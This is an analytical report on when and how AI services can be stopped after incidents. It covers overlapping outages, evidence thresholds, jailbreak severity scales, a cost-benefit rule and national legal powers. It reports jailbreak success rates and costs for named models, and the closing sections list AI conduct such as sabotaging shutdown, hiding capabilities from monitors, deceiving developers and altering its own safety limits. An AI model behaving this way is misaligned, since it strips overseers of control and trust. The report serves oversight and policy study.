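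Using several suppliers didn't protect everyone. The coding tool Cursor uses models from more than one company, and it blamed its problems that morning on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### Shared infrastructure

Grok and Claude may well have failed for the same reason. Their outages began within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes SpaceX's AI business apologising to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Press reports disagree about which Claude models failed, but each lists only some of them. A partial failure would fit the loss of one data centre out of several, since Anthropic also uses other companies' machines.

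Anthropic did not name Memphis in its early statements, so the connection remains a reasonable guess. If it is right, a company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup had two suppliers that partly depended on the same site. It could have learned this only by asking both suppliers where their models ran.

The Memphis site doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure, because there is no public sign that OpenAI used it. There is also no evidence of a wider fault. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had no reported downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally.

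Shared infrastructure has disrupted AI services on other days. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds each had a large failure in October 2025 that affected users of AI services. On 23 July 2026, a network failure at an outside infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. OpenAI reported that the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption. Such protection might also treat a sudden rush of displaced users as an attack, so a supplier expecting a rush should adjust its protection beforehand.

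### Overflow

Some people on social media suggested that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*, an earlier report from IBTimes Australia, mentions increased activity at rival chatbots during another ChatGPT outage. However, the studies of share trading suggest that many users wait instead of switching.

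Overflow can happen inside one company. OpenAI described an incident in which one of several copies of a database became unavailable. Traffic moved to the remaining copies, which slowed under the extra load, and requests began to fail. Other parts of the system then retried their failed requests, adding more traffic. ChatGPT users had more errors than usual for about 53 minutes, and at the worst point about 18% of requests failed.

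Moving traffic works when the remaining machines have spare capacity. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers redirected requests away from a region with reduced capacity and restored service within an hour of the first errors. A gateway that moves customers between companies also needs the new supplier to have spare capacity. It should wait longer after each failed attempt, so that retries don't overload a supplier near its limit.

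OpenAI's explanation for 3 September, a routing error, is evidence against overflow but doesn't quite rule it out. A routing error can itself overload a service, and extra users would make the overload worse. On 14 July, according to OpenAI, a configuration change had sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI could settle the question by checking its logs for an unusual rise in requests between 6:23 and 7:43 on the morning of 3 September.

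### Coincidence

AI services fail often enough that some outages will overlap by chance. In late July, The Next Web (2026) counted about 18 incidents a month on OpenAI's status page. If these incidents began at random times, the chance of one starting during any three-hour Claude outage would be about 7%. Most of them were much smaller than the ChatGPT outage on 3 September, which drew more user reports than any other ChatGPT outage in over a year.

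A stricter calculation would count only serious ChatGPT outages. If there is one a month, the chance that it starts during a particular three-hour Claude outage is about 0.4%. But if Claude has 30 such outages in a year, the chance that at least one of them coincides with a serious ChatGPT outage is about 11%. Coincidence is therefore a plausible explanation for ChatGPT's part in the events, especially as OpenAI gave a separate cause. Coincidence is less plausible for Grok and Claude, which failed seven minutes apart and had a known connection.

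Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises a study of AI service disruptions by Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector. The study used US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 and counted a disruption day when a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

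Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. These counts can't be compared directly as a measure of reliability, because the services had different thresholds. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median and therefore its threshold. As its users multiplied, a fairly ordinary problem could pass that threshold. ChatGPT's threshold was much higher, yet it had four of the five days with the most reports.

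The count of disruption days is more useful for judging overlaps. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, so about three of Gemini's seven disruption days would have fallen on the same dates by chance. A customer with Claude as its main supplier and Gemini as its backup should expect some days when both have disruptions, even if the causes are unrelated. On those days, the two disruptions may overlap for only minutes or occur at different hours.

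The best protection against several suppliers failing at once depends on the cause. A third supplier helps if two fail by coincidence, but not if all three rent machines in the same building. To avoid shared infrastructure, customers need to know where each supplier runs its models. To protect against overload from displaced users, they need suppliers with more spare capacity. A deliberate stop makes this overload much more likely than an ordinary outage does, because users know that the service may not return for weeks. But whoever orders the stop can warn the other suppliers. Even an hour's notice would let them postpone work that can wait and start loading smaller models before the displaced users arrive.

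## Deciding whether the incident calls for a stop

A provider that learns of a possible serious incident must choose between stopping the service immediately and waiting for proof. Stopping over a false alarm deprives users of a useful service, but more people may be harmed while the provider waits. Regulators face the same choice, usually with less information.

### What the evidence has to show

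Suppose a hospital reports that a patient nearly died after following a chatbot's advice about a medicine. One severe case doesn't show how many other people are at risk, so the provider can search its logs for similar questions and run them through the model again. The case for a stop is much stronger if hundreds of ordinary questions produce the same advice than if only one odd conversation does, because the provider can probably fix an isolated problem while the service runs.

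A stop is useful only if it would prevent further harm. A model may have done serious damage, but if the provider has already corrected it, withdrawing it now would protect nobody. Sometimes a stop prevents only part of the remaining harm. Switching off an image generator that makes fake sexual pictures of real people stops it from making more, but the existing pictures keep circulating.

The provider also needs some reason to think that its service caused the harm, but rarely needs full proof. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe's on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March. Perez notes that the US regulator acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Two crashes of a new aircraft within five months were hard to explain by chance, and airlines could carry many of the passengers on other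 aircraft.

The decision should also depend on whether the same harm could occur without the service. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company prepares for in advance. One is that the risk must be "net new", roughly meaning that the model adds a danger that didn't already exist. Whether the harm could occur anyway matters most for deliberate misuse, because withdrawing one tool achieves little if attackers can easily find an equally good one.

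### What a single provider cannot see

Usually, no single organisation has all this evidence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, says that incidents become known mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The developer knows how the model behaves and the deployer sees what happens to its customers, but confidentiality clauses typically prevent each from seeing the other's data. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the original model, a deployer's changes to it or the way people use it.

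Suppose 20 companies build health apps on the same model, and each averages one complaint a month about dangerous advice. After an update, each gets two. Chance alone would give a company two or more in about one month in four, so none of the 20 has much reason to worry. Only someone who could see all the complaints would notice that the total had risen from 20 to 40, a level that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 months.

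Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether the triggers in AI incident rules would catch harm like this. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention. Five cover whether AI contributed, whether the incident falls within the rules' scope, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it does permanent damage in other countries. Another immediately escalates a few kinds of event, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The remaining two are for grouping incidents with a shared cause and identifying near misses.

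Five of the ten incidents tested against the criteria met the standard for international coordination, two called for an alert to other countries, and three called for neither.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | An immediate trigger applied |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexual deepfakes of real people | Escalate | Grouping revealed the scale |
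| ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate | Grouping revealed the scale |
| Researchers found an exposed database of AI agents' access keys | Alert | A near miss pointed to a wider weakness |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause of the attack |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but less well for the deepfakes. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 of these images an hour. An assessor might rate each image's severity at two or three out of five, too low to escalate, so the incident looked serious only when assessors treated the images as one case.

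Even then, the result is less certain than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the mental distress reached level four in any category of harm. Each scored three in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine scores. An assessor who followed it strictly might have called only for an alert in both cases.

The school-shooting case shows that deciding whether to stop a service is different from deciding whether to report something. Switching off ChatGPT would probably not have prevented the attack, but a call to the police might have.

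Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would work. The researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and other assessors might have decided differently. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because most of the cases were already known to be serious.

Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers can see most dangers early but have the least institutional incentive to report them. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, while the police or a hospital may see a resulting injury without knowing that AI was involved. Perez adds that laws often leave the company to judge whether its own service has crossed the threshold for action.

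Sharing data among developers would help, but it would not reveal everything. One of the ten cases was a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors found the connection between the campaigns. According to Gomez and colleagues, even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it.

### Harm without a starting date

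Some harm has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that triggered whenever such harm exists would trigger every week, and people would soon ignore it, while one that required a distinct event might never trigger.

The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In a group of some 700 million people, many would be seriously unwell even if they had never used it, and some may use it because they are unwell. A provider needs to know whether its service makes people's distress worse.

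Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes, as banks do when they monitor fraud losses. The provider would measure the normal rate and investigate if it rose past an agreed limit. If the share of ChatGPT users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.08% after an update, about 70,000 more people would show them each week. The provider could then return a random half of users to the previous version and see whether their rate fell. The result would be much better evidence of cause than the original figure.

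This method needs common definitions. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might severely weaken a person's ability to think or act independently. It found them in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can add that result to OpenAI's or compare the two directly, because they measure different things. Both also come from one-off studies, whereas an alarm needs continuous measurement.

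If a service was harmful from the start, its normal rate already includes the harm, so watching for changes won't raise an alarm unless things get worse. A regulator would still have to decide whether the normal rate is acceptable, perhaps by comparing users with similar people who don't use the service.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study is the best available account of what happens after AI systems cause harm. Perez coded 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

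| Outcome | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

About 80% of the incidents (972) involved no stop. In 632 of these, a stop was possible in principle, but someone would first have had to create the authority or the technology for it. Authority was missing in 506 of the 632. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

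Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, more than any other mechanism. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off another 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system caused the other 32.

Which element was missing depended on the type of harm. Authority was missing in 83% to 92% of the relevant cases when the harm was informational, social or economic, but in only 20% when it was physical. Systems that acted with little human supervision were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for those that didn't act on their own.

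These figures depend on difficult judgements. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules written beforehand. The table below gives the models' agreement before that step. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judgement | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
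|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

The agreement is modest, especially on whether anyone could have acted. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

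The split between missing authority and missing technology is weaker still, because Perez has no measure of agreement for it. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable filter would count many of them as missing technology instead. The finding that most harmful systems keep running is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure of 506.

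The study doesn't show that somebody should have stopped all 972 systems. In one incident, a security robot in a shopping centre ran into a small child, who was scraped and bruised. In another, a Tesla driver died in a crash that was over in moments. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, so the 972 include systems whose incidents ended before anyone could react. Perez also didn't examine whether a stop would have done more good than harm.

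The 340 cases in which somebody had the authority and the technical means to act are the most relevant to the decision whether to stop. Some of the people in charge may have lacked evidence or been unwilling to lose money, and others may have had good reasons to keep the system running.

### Grading a jailbreak

Fable 5 was withdrawn over a jailbreak before there was an agreed way to judge jailbreaks. If every jailbreak were grounds for a stop, almost every model would have to be stopped. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

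On 30 June 2026, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. The first two cover what the attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the technique could lead to a real attack.

| Part of the scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
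| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In a fuller draft in July, Anthropic added the four scores to produce a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or no fix is likely soon.

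Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

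The technique in Amazon's report would probably have scored zero too, since all the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. The scale Anthropic proposed therefore supported its own side of the argument. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the provider to do the scoring.

A moving baseline can also lead companies to leave a shared weakness in place, even though fixing it everywhere would make people safer. If five companies sell models with the same dangerous weakness, each can give its own jailbreak a score of zero because the other four models are just as weak. A low score is a reason not to stop one model alone, but it isn't enough to decide whether all five companies need to act.

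CNAS proposed its own test a few days before Anthropic's. Like Anthropic's, it covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. It also covers whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or throughout an AI agent's long task. Lasting through a long task could make a jailbreak much more useful to an attacker. CNAS wants government testers to reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk, from a simple fix to cutting off public access.

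The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates each of four components from zero to three and again gives the most weight to capability gain. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

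These scales would all help a provider and a government discuss a jailbreak in the same terms, but they don't measure what users would lose if the service stopped. Two equally severe jailbreaks could call for different responses if one model is easy to replace and the other runs a hospital's triage system.

### Weighing the harm against the loss

The rule below is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or company policy. It compares the harm that a stop prevents with what users lose, averaged over each use of the service. Stopping is better if

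*h* − *s* × *h′* > *v* × (1 − *s* × *r*) + *s* × *c*

Here *h* is the average harm per use, *h′* is the harm per use of the substitute, *s* is the share of use that switches, and *v* is the value of one use. Users who switch keep a fraction *r* of that value and incur a switching cost *c*.

The left side is the harm the stop prevents, which is all the harm at the original service minus the harm that moves to the substitute. The right side is what users lose from the stop. People who can't switch lose the full value of each use, while those who switch lose a little quality and bear the switching cost.

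Suppose each use is worth 10 cents and causes 6 cents of harm on average, such as a one-in-a-million chance of an injury valued at $60,000. Users who switch keep 90% of the value and pay 1 cent per use. The table gives three cases, in cents per use.

| Case | *s* | *h′* | Harm prevented | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users can switch to a safer service | 80% | 0.6 | 5.52 | 3.60 | Gain of 1.92 |
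| Few users can switch to a safer service | 20% | 0.6 | 5.88 | 8.40 | Loss of 2.52 |
| Most users switch to an equally harmful service | 80% | 6.0 | 1.20 | 3.60 | Loss of 2.40 |

The service does more good (10 cents) than harm (6 cents) in all three cases. A stop still makes sense in the first case because most users can get nearly the same benefit elsewhere with a tenth of the harm. At 100 million uses a day, the gain from stopping would be $1.92 million a day.

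If the substitute is this safe, stopping is justified once about 54% of use can switch to it. The harm needed to justify a stop is 4.1 cents per use when 80% can switch, and 8.5 cents when only 20% can. A provider that arranges good fallbacks before an incident can therefore justify stopping on much weaker signs of harm.

The third case is an example of leakage. When 80% of use switches to a substitute, a stop is worthwhile only if the substitute is less than half as harmful as the original. An equally harmful substitute can be worse than having no substitute. If nobody could switch, stopping would be right whenever the harm exceeded the 10-cent value of a use. If 80% switched to a service with the same fault, the harm would have to exceed 18 cents, because users would bear the cost of moving and most of the harm would continue.

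The harm done through a substitute service depends heavily on which one people choose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who switched from Astra to Neon would succeed about four times as often per attempt, and one who switched from Neon to Astra about a quarter as often.

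Attackers can also pick the weakest service. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for universal jailbreaks in four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000 of testing. If a provider stops a service to prevent misuse, the most relevant substitute is the one attackers would switch to, even if few ordinary users would.

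Attackers may also be more willing to switch than other users. Suppose only 20% of ordinary use moves elsewhere, but 95% of attackers find an equally useful tool. The stop would prevent 5% of the harm, or 0.3 cents per use, at a cost of about 8.4 cents. The provider would then do better to restrict the dangerous function or, if it can identify the attackers, suspend their accounts.

### What the rule leaves out

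The rule treats a cent of benefit to one person as equal to a cent of harm to another. The people shown in sexual deepfakes get no benefit from the image generator and never agreed to the risk, so a regulator might reasonably count harm to them more heavily. If it counted all harm double in the second case above, the loss of 2.52 cents would become a gain of 3.36 cents.

Gomez and colleagues also want severity scales to account for who is affected. A chatbot that encourages a delusion can do much more damage to a user with psychosis than to a healthy one. An average over all users would hide this difference, so a provider should apply the rule separately to vulnerable groups when it can identify them.

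Some costs continue after a stop ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, and the government replaced it with a similar one. Perez reports that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself may have caused some of this. An AI provider could similarly lose customers permanently, and a government that expects this may hesitate to order even a short stop.

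Permanent harm needs separate treatment because nobody can undo it after a wrong decision. A provider can usually restore a service it stopped by mistake, but it can't recover stolen model weights once copies have spread. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether people can contain the damage, regain control, repair the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Restoring society may fail even when the other steps succeed.

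Rare catastrophes also make the calculation unreliable. Suppose a service with 100 million uses a day has a 1-in-10,000 daily chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The average harm is 10 cents per use, but it falls to 1 cent if the chance is 1 in 100,000. If users have good substitutes, following the rule would mean stopping the service in the first case but not in the second. Before a disaster, nobody could tell from tests or incident records which of the two probabilities was correct.

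For such dangers, Gomez and colleagues would act on certain events without waiting for injuries. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Someone must still judge how likely the harm is, but agreeing on a list of these events in advance keeps people from arguing about it during an emergency.

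Uncertainty about ordinary harm is easier to handle, and waiting for more evidence is sometimes better than stopping immediately. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a fault causes 12 cents of harm per use and a 50% chance that the alarm is false, and a test will settle the question by tomorrow. The expected harm is still 6 cents per use, so with a good substitute, stopping today gains an expected $1.92 million.

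Now suppose that any stop, however short, costs users another $5 million because they must move their work elsewhere and back. If the provider stops the service today, there is a 50% chance that the stop will prove unnecessary, so the expected waste is $2.5 million. That is more than the $1.92 million it would gain, so it should wait for the test. If the extra cost were $2 million, the expected waste would be $1 million, and the provider should stop the service at once.

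Waiting to stop a service is harder to justify if the provider can learn just as much with it switched off. The provider can usually keep running the model on its own machines, replay old conversations and test possible repairs. Some harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, appear only over weeks of real use. To study those, the provider could leave the service running for a small group who know the risk and have agreed to close monitoring.

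## Finding the legal power to act

A provider can usually stop its own service without a special law, because its contracts let it suspend access. A government needs a special law to force a stop, and few governments have one.

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that they give an authority the power to order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require companies to build systems that someone can halt.

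| Law | Who can order a stop or must carry one out | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, national authorities and the European Commission | A suspected risk or a breach of the rules |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and the responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
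| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the Act, after an investigation |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-generated content |

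Even seven is a generous count, because Perez found that only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older act provide a way to stop a running system. The others restrict a service or somebody's use of it. The California law, for example, requires a provider to cancel the licensee's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. With an ordinary chatbot, stopping the system and closing the service have much the same effect, since users lose it either way. The difference matters more with an AI agent, which may keep working after the company closes the service customers used to reach it.

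Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply. A regulator with authority over a model's developer may therefore lack the same authority over a cloud company that runs its own copies of the model.

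Company policies don't fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say in their safety frameworks when they would delay or withhold a new model, but the frameworks don't cover models already running. Microsoft's general AI standard is more useful after an incident because it tells developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long the change would take to reach every user.

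### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats tools that rank emergency patients as high-risk, so the hospital triage tool from the earlier example falls under its strictest rules. If the tool ranks a patient too low and the patient dies, Article 26 requires the hospital to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The hospital must also suspend use of the tool if it has reason to think the tool is risky even when staff follow the instructions. The Act makes no exception for a hospital without a fallback, so obeying it could put patients in more danger.

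Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or certain violations affecting people in several EU countries.

The national authority can then investigate. If it finds that the tool breaks the rules and presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to make the provider correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't, the authority must restrict or ban the tool. EU product law normally gives the provider at least 10 working days to respond before the authority decides. If both sides used all the available time, the process would take about six weeks, not counting the investigation. In an urgent case, the authority can skip the response period and set a much shorter deadline.

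Article 82 covers high-risk tools that follow all the rules but are still dangerous. The authorities can require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. Article 83 deals with formal failures, such as missing technical documents, and also allows a recall. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a tool that customers already use, so the authorities have some power over running systems. But they can't order anyone to use the "stop button" that Article 14 requires in high-risk systems.

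A general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk. In that case, the most relevant power is in Article 93, which allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. A provider could challenge the measure in the EU's courts, although a challenge doesn't normally suspend a Commission decision.

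Providers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The systemic risks listed in the code include people losing the ability to shut a model down. But each company judges for itself whether its models' risks are acceptable.

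Perez mainly criticizes the Act for specifying who must notify whom, but not how those parties should stop a system together. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A company can also become the legal provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on it, even if the original developer still runs the model. The company with the legal duty to act may then be unable to switch the model off.

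In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone many of the high-risk duties. The dates in the original Act are therefore no longer reliable for working out when those duties apply.

### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than any other in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to do so.

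Systems that were already running when the Vietnamese law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can suspend them for a risk of serious harm alone, whereas they can suspend newer systems only after a serious incident.

Korea's emergency shutdown power also works before anyone is hurt. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might ask a company to activate one that doesn't exist. There is also no lead agency. Under Korea's newer AI act, the minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

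Chinese regulators have broad powers over AI services, though these powers are mostly designed to control content. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

China's 2026 measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. Perez found no similar duty to preserve evidence in any other law in the survey. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, roughly $28,000, even when the service has damaged people's health, so the threat of closure probably matters more to a large company.

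Several other countries, including the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Regulators there have to rely on powers in other laws, as Italy did when it used privacy law to block ChatGPT.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Both laws give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

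Both laws treat a loss of control that kills or injures someone as a critical safety incident. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a few people dangerous medical advice each day probably doesn't meet either description.

Neither state gives the office that receives a report any power to stop the model, and Perez notes that neither law ensures that the office has the expertise to respond. A report could still help if it prompts the company to act or reaches a regulator with other powers.

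Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none of the laws requires them to end the conversation. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have required the chatbot to stop responding after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

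### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay

The US government had no AI law to rely on, so it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These let it act within a day, without first showing that the models had caused harm. Most export-control decisions are also hard to challenge because Congress has exempted them from the usual law on court review of federal agencies.

But export controls are poorly suited to most incidents because they concern foreign access. They would be of little use against a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to Americans. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

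President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 about a week before that action. It directs officials to work with developers on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Its section on the framework expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The order assigns security tasks to five officials but puts none of them in charge, and none has the power to halt a running model.

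The GPT-5.6 delay also rested on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda with the government's AI testing body in 2024. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the model's release at the government's request, then released it publicly around 9 July. Perez says the company complied under protest. OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier.

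A voluntary delay is quick, but it leaves the company with nothing to appeal, and the government doesn't have to publish its reasons or set an end date. Using the same approach on an established service would be much riskier, because hospitals and other users could lose access through a private agreement they had no say in.

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of internal and external checks, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the accord leaves room for future regulation.

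### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would carry it out through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. If its phrase "such technology" means a single model, it would not cover a new model in its first year, because that model would have earned nothing the year before. CISA could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of enactment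 and every year after that.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would carry out any order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

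When CISA writes the detailed rules, it must consider requiring a wider set of graduated measures. These include slowing inference, reducing computing power, disabling a dangerous function, and moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't require CISA to adopt any of these measures, so companies might never have to prepare a backup.

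The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had already occurred outside structured testing. Any one of four kinds of event would be enough:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
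- People lose control of the system, for example because it changes its own safety restrictions without permission.

Only the second kind requires deaths or damage, but a serious risk alone is never enough. If the medical chatbot gave 100 people a day dangerous advice and one in a hundred of them died, the tenth death would come after about ten days. Investigators would probably need much longer to connect the deaths to the chatbot.

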